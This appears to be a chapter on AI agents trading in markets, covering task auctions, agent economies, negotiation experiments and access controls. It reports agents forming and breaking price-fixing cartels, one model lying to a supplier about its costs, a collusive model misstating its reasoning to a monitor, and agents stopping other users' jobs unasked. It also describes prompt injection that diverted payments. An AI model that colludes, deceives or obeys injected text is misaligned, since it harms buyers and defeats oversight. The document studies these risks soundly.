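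Each of the four agents writes a short plan for the task. The system estimates the cost from the agent's price and the plan's length, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. It estimates the value mainly by having all the agents rate every plan from 0 to 5. The agent with the best balance of value and cost wins provisionally. Cheaper agents can then look at plans that won and lost on similar tasks and submit a better plan.

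| Arrangement | Search tasks solved | Price per million tokens | Coding tasks solved | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| CARROT router | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TensorOpera router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| Strategy auction, no second round | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
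| Strategy auction | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

The auction solved more tasks than the largest agent at a lower price, and bidding added less than 1% to the cost. FrugalGPT works like the rule of trying the cheap agent first, running one model after another until a checking program accepts an answer. Here it cost more than the largest agent and solved fewer tasks. The checker had trouble judging long pieces of work, so the $6.40 in the earlier example depends heavily on a reliable check.

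This is bidding's best result against competent central routers, and it involves no payments. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that a strategy auction isn't literally a market, because the agents don't price their own work. Bids in the contract net didn't include prices either. The two routers received only the task description, whereas the auction also used each agent's plan for the task, which a central router could request too.

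The scoring rule would also be easy to exploit if winning paid money. An agent could shorten its plan to look cheap, or give its rivals' plans low ratings. Neither was a problem in the experiment because the agents had nothing to gain.

### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps the same bid for life, so it is never asked to assess its chances. Agents whose bids are too high go bankrupt.

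The idea comes from Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, an economy of simple rules that each paired a condition with an action. Rules competed to act and accumulated wealth if their actions proved useful, so no central authority had to decide which rules deserved credit for a success. Qi and colleagues replaced the rules with agents that share one language model and differ only in their written instructions. One part of the instructions specifies when an agent is eligible to act, and another specifies what it should do.

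At every step, all the agents look at the work so far and decide whether they are eligible. The eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to whoever acted before it. The first agent pays the operator, and the last one receives the reward for the finished task. Suppose three agents handle a translation worth 10 credits:

1. A terminology agent bids 2, pays the operator 2 credits and collects the technical terms.
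2. A translation agent bids 4, pays the terminology agent 4 and writes a draft.
3. A checking agent bids 7, pays the translation agent 7, corrects the draft and collects the 10 credits.

The terminology agent makes 2 credits, and the other two make 3 each. If the translation is wrong and earns nothing, the checking agent loses 7 credits while the others keep their profits. After a few such losses it goes bankrupt. The surviving checking agents will tend to be those that don't act on bad drafts, and a translation agent whose drafts nobody buys will lose 4 credits each time. Over many tasks, losses therefore move back along the chain, although the first loss falls on the checking agent, which didn't write the bad draft.

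Agents also pay a periodic rent, which removes those that never do anything useful. This is close to Miller and Drexler's scheme for clearing out unused programs. The richest agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system rewrites the instructions of some failed agents and tries them again. A newcomer's bid is set just above its competitors' bids so that it wins its first auction. If it makes money at that price, it stays, and over time bids rise towards what the work is worth.

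Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles, in which agents pay more simply because they expect the next buyer to pay more. The drawback of fixed bids is that they can't reflect the particular task, so only an agent's decision about whether it is eligible takes the task into account. Once training ends, payments stop and the bids serve as a priority list.

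The system did well on most of the five kinds of task:

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0%, one agent with every tool |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, self-improving agents |
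| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Moving data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average | 930, an evolving coding agent |

The paper's main claim for MATH is that the economy raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%. But 57.0% comes from the best run, and the average was 43.9%, eight points below the single agent. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where some of the researchers work, repeats the 57% without mentioning this. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy scored 45.1% against the single agent's 44.3%, but the 45.1% may also be from a best run, since it comes from the same comparison.

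The economy's agents could write only short passages on MATH, so the rise from 15.9% to 43.9% is still a large improvement. The financial and scientific results are better than the comparisons even on average, but each test had only 20 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 5 percentage points.

To find out what produced the gains, Qi and colleagues tested the system on the financial tasks with parts removed. Without the auction, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one task in 20. It fell to 33.5% when the system did not copy successful agents, and to 26.0% when it did not create new variants of failed ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from revising the agents' instructions in response to success and failure. The payments help decide which agents to revise, but a central program could also do that from a record of results. On MATH,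 changing the rent or the rewards reduced average accuracy by only two to five points.

The researchers wondered whether an agent with every tool would take over the financial economy. The number of such agents briefly rose and then fell back to one, while specialists in particular tools spread. This is some evidence that the economy rewards specialisation, at least when every agent runs on the same model.

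One operator runs the whole economy, supplying the model, issuing the virtual money, judging the results and deciding which agents to copy. It also restricts access before bidding begins. On the financial tasks, the researchers allowed each specialist exactly one tool. Bankruptcy removes an agent that wastes credits, but not one that leaks a customer file while doing profitable work. It may not remove colluding agents either. Qi and colleagues show that a group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money overall.

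The societies have been small, with 10 to 17 agents, according to John. The team still plans to compare them against a single model with the same computing budget, which would be a much fairer test. Constantine, Pan and Ganesh are trying a similar approach for mathematical proofs in *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* and have preliminary results.

### Agents that learn what to bid

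Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the agents in Economy of Minds aren't really economic actors because they don't try to make a profit. In their system, from October 2026, each agent buys unfinished work from the previous one and resells it, as in Economy of Minds, but it learns how much to bid. A small neural network estimates what the work will be worth after the agent has improved it, minus the agent's costs. The agent then bids a fraction of that estimate, and typically lowers the fraction after winning and raises it after losing.

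Such a market can collapse if it has too few buyers. The researchers simulated a network of translators in which translating French to English cost 50 cents directly but 2 cents through Spanish. When only one agent could do each step, the buyer of the Spanish text had no rivals and bid almost nothing. The agent that had translated the French into Spanish couldn't recover its costs, so it left the market, and the agents before it lost their buyer. With two agents per step, two of the four bidding methods kept the market going, and with four agents all of them did. Coase's theory suggests another remedy when only one agent can do a step, which is to put that step and the one before it inside the same firm.

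Even with several buyers, the work may not go to the best agent, because each agent bids less than the work is worth to it. Suppose one agent could produce $10 of value after its costs and bids $6, while another could produce $7 and bids $6.50. The second agent wins, and $3 of value is lost. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study how large these losses can be in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. An established result guarantees that these auctions achieve at least 63% of the best possible value. They prove that the guarantee rises to about 82% if the second-best agent is always worth at least half of what the best one is worth on average. In simulations with data on real models, the losses were often much smaller than these limits allow.

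Close competition between models is therefore good for this kind of auction, though it also reduces the benefit of choosing carefully among them. The guarantees assume that agents know the expected value and cost of their own work, and the models in MarketBench failed mainly at estimating these. Training the bidders, as Gemp and colleagues do, is one way to address this problem.

Their best result is on a simulated news market. Eight publisher agents, two for each of four separate document collections, sell evidence to an agent that writes the answer. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for one central agent using the same small model. A central agent with a larger model got 78.8% but cost about ten times as much. The market's accuracy depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid, and was only 40.0% with another standard training method.

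The gains were smaller on other tasks. On HotpotQA, where agents combine facts from several paragraphs, the market and the central agent both scored about 85%. On difficult mathematics problems, the auction scored 74.8% and a central router with written instructions scored 72.6%, for a similar amount of work. The difference is statistically significant, but the auction had learned from training problems and the router had not. A router trained on the same problems might have scored as well.

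These markets also relied on some central judgement. On the news and HotpotQA tasks, a separate language model scored each agent from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the current step, and the agents based their bids on those scores. Rating every agent at every step is much of what a router does. Gemp and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their agents' inability to work in parallel. They haven't yet tested the market against malicious or colluding bidders.

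## Agents that buy and sell for people

The agents in these auctions mostly worked for a single operator, who chose the models and judged the results. But when a purchasing agent hires a stranger's translation agent, it deals with an agent whose principal wants a higher price. Researchers have let agents with opposing interests trade with each other. In one experiment the agents traded employees' real belongings, and the rest were simulations. The agents could usually close a deal, but problems arose when some agents were more capable than others, when sellers lied, and when each agent did what seemed best for its own principal.

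### A market for colleagues' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). A program then picked agents at random in the messaging service Slack, and the chosen agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal, but nobody could intervene once the market had started.

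Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, where employees exchanged the goods their agents had traded. Agents in that market listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

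In the mixed markets, people with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that sellers who gave those instructions had asked for in their interviews.

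These price differences are transfers, since the extra $27 for the bike came from the buyer. The extra deals could be a real gain, or they could be deals that someone with Haiku would otherwise have made.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. They could also see all four sets of results when they answered, which nobody in an ordinary market could. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage only because it had run the same sales several times.

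The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. One told Claude it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Nobody was trying to cheat, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. Some mistakes were minor, such as when one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The trial is good evidence that agents can find and complete deals between honest people, but it provides little evidence about deals between strangers.

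A better model is the only remedy for having a weaker agent that has any evidence behind it. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. Anthropic didn't test any market rule that would protect people with weaker agents. Who supplies the agent also matters. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne distinguishes agents that a platform provides from agents that users bring. A platform's agent might never mention a competitor's better offer, and most users would still find it helpful. People who can't tell that their agent overpaid by a few dollars probably won't notice an offer it left out.

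### Buyers that take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

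A purchase counts as a success only if it meets all the customer's requirements, and a success is worth twice the average price of the items. For example, a customer wants tacos, which cost $12 on average, from a restaurant with free parking. If the agent pays $11 at a restaurant that has tacos and free parking, the customer gains $24 − $11 = $13. If it pays $9 at one without free parking, the customer loses $9. The agent therefore has to find out about parking, which may not be in the listing, before it compares prices.

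With an ordinary text search, the leading models did better than choosing either at random or by lowest price among restaurants with the right food. When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Much of that result was due to the search, though, because a directory that can identify the three businesses that best suit a customer already does most of what a central router would do.

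When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever chose the third. This would reward sellers for speed over quality. A translation agent that instantly quotes $120 would beat one that reads the report before quoting $45.

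The researchers then had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals and two kinds of prompt injection to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the business that used it.

Better agents helped against manipulation, and better search helped customers find a good match. Neither clearly fixes the bias towards first offers, because Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may show less of this bias. A market rule that held all offers until a deadline and then delivered them together might be more dependable. Smith's contract net similarly announced when bidding would close. Bansal and colleagues tested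 neither such a rule nor limits on whom an agent may pay. Those limits could have blocked some of the diverted payments even when an agent had been deceived.

### Sellers that undercut each other into bankruptcy

Magentic Marketplace gave businesses no chance to adjust their prices from one day to the next. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, studied what happens when they can. In the first of their two markets, which they call The Crash, five firms sell the same product for a simulated year, and one language model makes the decisions for all five. Each firm starts with $500. A unit of stock costs $1 and overheads are $2 a day. A day goes like this:

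1. Each firm sees some of its rivals' prices from the day before, along with its own recent sales and costs.
2. It sets a price and buys stock.
3. About 30 customers arrive. Each looks at a few firms, chosen at random, and buys from the cheapest.
4. The firm pays its overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. If its cash falls below zero, it leaves the market for good.

How much a firm gains by undercutting depends on how many prices each customer sees. If all five prices differ and nobody runs out of stock, sales divide up as follows:

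| Firm | Customers see one price | Customers see three | Customers see all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Second cheapest | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Third cheapest | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fourth cheapest | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Most expensive | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A firm that makes a fifth of the sales sells six units a day, so it needs a price of about $1.33 to cover its stock and overheads, before tax. When each customer sees three firms' prices, the two most expensive firms sell nothing. They cut their prices, which makes other firms the most expensive, and those firms cut theirs. Once the price is below $1, every sale loses money, and the cheapest firm makes the most sales. Once all but one of the firms have failed, the remaining firm can charge far more than any of them did before.

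With customers seeing three prices, the models behaved very differently:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with different random seeds. The 87% is therefore 13 firms out of 15, and because firms in the same market hurt each other's results, the sample is closer to three independent observations than to fifteen. The gap between Gemini and Sonnet is probably real, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 could be chance.

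The researchers then told some of the firms to keep their price above cost and not follow rivals' price cuts. When customers saw only one price, giving three of the five firms this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate to between 13% and 20%. When customers saw three prices, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms still failed with three firms instructed, and GPT-5.4 firms failed more often than when none had the instruction. The Gemini rate fell to 7% only when all five firms had it. When customers saw all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

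Economists usually expect customers to benefit from seeing more prices, so it's strange that this should wreck a market. Karten and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive undercutting, but firms that obeyed the instruction wouldn't have sold below cost, so undercutting can't easily explain the last result. The sales table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that when customers see every price, the cheapest firm gets all the business and the other four still have to pay overheads and tax. By the paper's profit formula, a firm that buys and sells nothing uses up its $500 in 51 days.

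Real sellers can sometimes escape this by cutting their overheads or selling something different. For example, a translator with a good legal glossary isn't interchangeable with one that has none. The finding therefore applies to markets for identical goods whose sellers have small reserves, and doesn't show that buyers in general should see fewer prices. Some services that agents sell, such as looking up a word or converting a file, may fit that description fairly well.

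Training worked better than instructions in some respects. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for profits and a healthy market. The market's stability score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to as much as 0.64. When untrained competitors shared a market with trained firms, 68% of them survived, compared with none before. However, the training markets lasted 32 days instead of 365, and the competitors never learned. A competitor that adapted might learn to exploit a firm that refuses to cut its price.

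### One seller with many names

Agent Bazaar's second market tests for fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and only the seller knows a car's condition. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer, and one in poor condition $5,000. One dishonest operator runs three, six or nine of the sellers. It sells only poor cars, advertises them as better, and gives each of its sellers a different writing style so that they seem unrelated.

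Buyers vote on whether each description was accurate, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten. This would normally expose a dishonest seller, but the operator runs several seller identities, called Sybil identities, and can create new ones for free. When an identity's reputation drops below 0.3, the operator replaces it with a new one, which starts at 0.8.

A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car described as mint loses $40,000, and would have to buy eight genuine mint cars at the same price to make that up. Even a low rate of fraud can therefore wipe out buyers' gains from honest trades.

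The buyers were fairly hard to fool. With three identities, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, even though it controlled three quarters of the sellers. But with nine identities, the number of bids also fell from about ten per round to six, because buyers turned down more listings. Some of that drop was unavoidable with only three honest sellers left. The rest is an example of what the economist George Akerlof called the market for lemons, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones stop buying both.

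Reputation scores gave buyers a useful clue, but buyers didn't use it consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while dishonest identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused to deal with anyone below 0.9 would have avoided nearly all of the fraud, including fraud by new identities at 0.8, but it would also have refused every honest newcomer. An honest translator faces the same difficulty under AgentCap's supplier register.

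Karten and colleagues tried to make buyers more sceptical by telling them to compare the asking price with the usual range for the claimed condition, check the seller's reputation and look for patterns across listings. With six dishonest identities and Gemini buyers, these instructions cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%. Trade stayed about the same, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Training a buyer added less. Over seven rounds of training in a single run, its rate of detecting fraudulent listings rose from 88% to 92%.

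A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. On the researchers' overall score for both markets, Mistral 7B got 0.57 and the much larger Gemma 3 27B got 0.35. The researchers' own model came first out of 20 with 0.79, but they had trained it on the same two kinds of market that the score measures.

Karten and colleagues tested only remedies that act on the buyer. They didn't test identity checks or entry fees, which would have directly targeted the source of the operator's advantage, free new names. Still, theirs is one of the few trials so far in which someone deliberately tries to cheat under many names, and the attack was profitable even though buyers could see every seller's reputation.

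### Sellers that keep prices high

The firms in The Crash would all have done better if none of them had cut its price. That outcome is bad for buyers, and language models have reached it in other experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the models' instructions had a large effect on how far above that level they set prices.

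The risk of retaliation by rivals seems to be part of why the models avoided cutting prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by inserting worries about a price war into a model's written reasoning and rerunning the experiment from that point. The model then chose significantly higher prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement, by watching what the others charged last time.

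Standard economic theory gives a condition for it to last. Suppose *n* translation agents all charge the same high price and share a profit of $10 a day. One of them could undercut the rest by a cent and take nearly the whole $10, but only for a day, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Let *δ* be what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth to a seller today, so that 0.9 means 90 cents. Keeping the price high is then worth

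*(10 / n) / (1 − δ)*,

and this is at least $10 only if

*δ ≥ 1 − 1/n*.

*δ* has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.8 with five. High prices should therefore be easiest to sustain when there are few sellers and they put a lot of weight on future profits.

Experiments mostly agree. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports how far language models that valued future profits raised prices above the level that ordinary competition would produce:

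| Number of patient sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

The simple theory doesn't predict the rise in prices from two sellers to three, although three sellers took longer to settle. Prices fell when some sellers were less patient than others. When a language model competed with a Q-learning agent, an older kind of pricing program that learns by trial and error, neither could keep prices up. The Q-learning agent couldn't interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

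This partly explains why the same technology produces cartels in one simulation and bankruptcies in another. Two or three similar sellers that can survive a price war have good reason to avoid one. The Crash had five sellers and a tax that drained their savings, and customers who compared several prices gave most of their business to the cheapest. But these experiments used different models and rules, and nobody has yet taken one market from collapse to collusion by changing one condition at a time.

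It is also hard to tell a healthy market from a collusive one. Sonnet 4.6's five firms all survived at an average price of $1.94, well above the $1.33 that covers stock and overheads. The instruction that saved firms in The Crash, to hold your price whatever rivals do, is what a cartel member would want its competitors to follow. If five competing companies agreed to give their agents that instruction, a competition authority would probably investigate.

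In Vending-Bench Arena, AI models run simulated vending machines at the same location and can negotiate openly by email. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, first built a single-player version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The magazine Inc. Russia describes games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be punished.

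Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements with competitors. The arena's cartels were therefore not very stable, as you would expect from the formula when a price one cent lower wins all of a rival's customers.

Newer models haven't become steadily less likely to collude. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did so less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against four for Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 colluded in six out of six runs. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four games with no collusion. Opus 5.5 had considered it about thirty times and rejected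 it each time.

A model's makers can apparently change whether it colludes, but refusing to collude doesn't make an agent honest. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. These tests involve only a handful of games, and the models knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider the results too thin for confident comparisons between models. Relying on better agents is also a problem because a selling agent's owner profits from collusion and so has little reason to pay for a model that refuses.

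The remaining option is to change the market's rules. The arena didn't test enforcement, because agents could complain to the management but it never acted. Banning messages between sellers would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal but not tacit collusion, since sellers can collude tacitly using only past prices. Another option is to monitor the reasoning that models write before they set a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in markets of two and three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level. The most collusive model was open about wanting to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself. More sellers and a mixture of pricing programs lowered prices in the experiments.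 A market's operator could encourage both, though more sellers may also push a market for identical goods towards The Crash.

### When each person has their own agent

People's agents can also get in each other's way when nobody is selling anything. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. They built 77 scenarios in which users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

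| What users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents that could message each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing code | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
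| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

On the computing budget, agents that couldn't message each other did worse still, at 7%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A permission that let each agent change only its own user's jobs would have protected those users, but might also have reduced what the group got done.

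Paliskara and colleagues found something that helped in each setting, but what helped usually differed between settings. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of team beat a team with no lead at every team size, so restricting access wasn't essential. The teams without a lead had lacked an agent responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most.

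In the clinic, new instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The researchers told agents to find urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The resulting success rate was higher than the coordinator's, although the coordinator didn't get the new instructions.

The group orders are the clearest test of an access control. A user might ask for only a side dish, and another user's agent would place the order without it. In 94% to 99% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time, because it checked out before reading its messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong with Opus 5. Agents honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns and in 47.4% when only one lead agent could check out.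 Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more, raising the rate to 73.1%.

The coordinator's advantage also came partly from receiving every user's request directly. Colleagues can give one agent all their requests, but a buyer and a seller usually won't, because each would be telling the other side's negotiator the most they would pay or the least they would accept.

Sharing information doesn't always solve the problem, either. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents each chose between two services. Service A could handle six jobs and service B could handle two, so the group could finish eight. The agents learned that A, which previously had no capacity, was working again. Choosing A was a sensible response to that evidence, but when all nine agents did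 so, they finished only six jobs and left B idle.

If each agent had instead picked A at random 81% of the time, the group would have finished 7.29 jobs on average. A central controller could send two agents to B and finish all eight jobs. Raising the price of A until some agents preferred B could have a similar effect, as in Google's auctions for space in crowded clusters. But the teams in those auctions differed in how hard it was for them to move, so a higher price led only some of them to leave. Nine identical agents might all leave A together. Neither this experiment nor *Worse Together* used prices, so whether prices would have helped these agents remains untested.

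## What a market needs from access controls

The dishonest car dealer in Agent Bazaar could lie about a car's condition, but the simulation did not let it take a buyer's money without a sale. Experimenters usually build in this kind of protection and then study something else. A market among strangers' agents has to provide this protection itself, mostly through access controls.

### Why trade depends on secure ownership

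Miller and Drexler argued in *Markets and Computation* that programmers had reinvented property rights. As early programs grew, bugs arose when one part changed data that another relied on. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which keeps each part's data private and lets other parts affect it only by sending requests. In a market, the same boundary also creates a reason to invest. If a translation agent controls its glossary, it can charge for work that uses the glossary and keep the income, so building a good one is worthwhile.

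A market needs access controls that prevent both unauthorized reading and tampering. A rival that can read the translator's glossary can match the translator's quality without paying to build its own, and with write access it can fill the glossary with errors. Someone who can alter the translator's invoices can redirect the company's $120 payment to another account.

Processor time and memory need owners too. A common scheduling rule gives every running program an equal turn on the processor. A program can then take time from other programs by starting copies of itself, so it has no need to buy any. A website that gives every agent account the same free allowance has the same weakness if one person can open many accounts.

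Miller and Drexler also pointed out that these protections have to come from the bottom layer of a system. Adding software can give a system new abilities, but it can't remove abilities that programs underneath already have. A marketplace can forbid its traders to read each other's files, but if the operating system allows such access, a program running outside the marketplace can ignore the rule.

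The argument shows that nobody *needs* to pay for what they can take, which is weaker than showing that nobody will. Suppose a rival can license the glossary at price *p*, or copy it at cost *c* with a chance *q* of having to pay a penalty *F*. Licensing is cheaper when

*p < c + q × F*.

Access controls make copying more expensive, and courts add the risk of a penalty. If a licence costs $45, copying is free and the penalty is $1,000, the law alone is enough to make buying cheaper than copying, on average, when the seller catches more than 4.5% of copiers. Catching that many may be hard when each copier is one of thousands of agents with no known owner.

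Sellers can avoid much of this by keeping their software and data to themselves. Miller and Drexler suggested running software on secured machines and selling its services over a network, which is how companies now sell access to most of the leading language models. A translator can sell translations this way without releasing its glossary. The buyer has a harder problem because it has to send the report, and its own access controls can't make the translator delete the text afterwards.

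### Money as a capability

Miller, Morningstar and Frantz later applied capabilities to money in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). They described a short program called a mint, which issues a currency and creates purses to hold it. Anyone who holds a purse can spend what is in it, and nobody else can change its balance. Only the holder of the mint can create new money.

To pay $120, the purchasing agent would do the following:

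1. It creates an empty purse and moves $120 into it from its main purse.
2. It sends the new purse to the translator with the order.
3. The translator moves the $120 into a purse of its own and starts work only if the transfer succeeds.

The translator has to move the money because passing on a capability doesn't remove it from the sender. Until the translator does so, the purchasing agent could still take the money back. The translator needs to trust the mint, but it doesn't need to trust the purchasing agent or know who it is.

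Under AgentCap, the company would need a separate rule to enforce its $200 limit. Here the company gives the agent a purse containing $200, and the agent can't spend more than the purse holds.

The paper also builds more complicated contracts from the same parts. In one, a buyer gets the right to buy shares at a fixed price before a deadline. The seller first hands the shares to a program, which releases them if the buyer pays in time and otherwise returns them, so the seller can't promise shares it doesn't have. Such a program could also hold the translator's fee until delivery. It could check that a file had arrived, but it would need a judge to decide whether the translation was good.

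These instruments need a trusted place to run. *Markets and Computation* concluded that machines that don't trust each other would need a third party to act as their bank. A purse also doesn't record what the money is for, so a hijacked agent with $200 can spend all of it on whatever the attacker wants.

### Removing one control at a time

To see which controls a market could replace with money, suppose the company buys its translation with all the usual protections except one.

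Without secure ownership, the translator could empty the company's account, or the company could take the finished translation without paying. A court can order either to repay a known sum, and an insurer can cover it. But if the company's customer files leak, no payment can retrieve the copies.

Without identity, a dishonest translator can deliver nonsense and come back under a new name. Miller and Drexler concluded that lists of bad sellers fail when new names are easy to get. Lists of good sellers still work, as long as nobody can claim another seller's name. To prevent this, a translator can sign its offers with a secret cryptographic key, which lets buyers recognise the translator from one job to the next without learning who owns it. Miller and Drexler also suggested that reviewers buy anonymously, so that a seller has to treat every customer as a possible reviewer.

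A newcomer with no record can post a bond, which it loses if its work fails. Suppose a fraudster can collect $120 for a worthless text that costs $1 to produce, and whoever judges disputes catches the fraud 60% of the time. If the fraudster keeps the fee either way, the bond has to exceed

*$119 / 0.6 ≈ $198*

to make the fraud unprofitable. Each job in progress needs its own bond, because otherwise the fraudster could cheat ten customers and lose only one. Bonds also cost honest sellers something. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of good translations, an honest translator loses about $4 per job.

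Still, money replaces identity better than it replaces the other controls, since a bond works even if nobody knows who posted it. But identity matters when the harm could be much larger than the bond. Losing $198 won't deter a translator that can sell a confidential report for $10,000, and a liability rule doesn't help if the company can't find anyone to sue.

Without a spending limit, a single mistake or prompt injection could cost the company everything in its account. Insurance could cover the loss, but an insurer would probably insist on a limit before setting a premium, because it would want to know the most it might have to pay.

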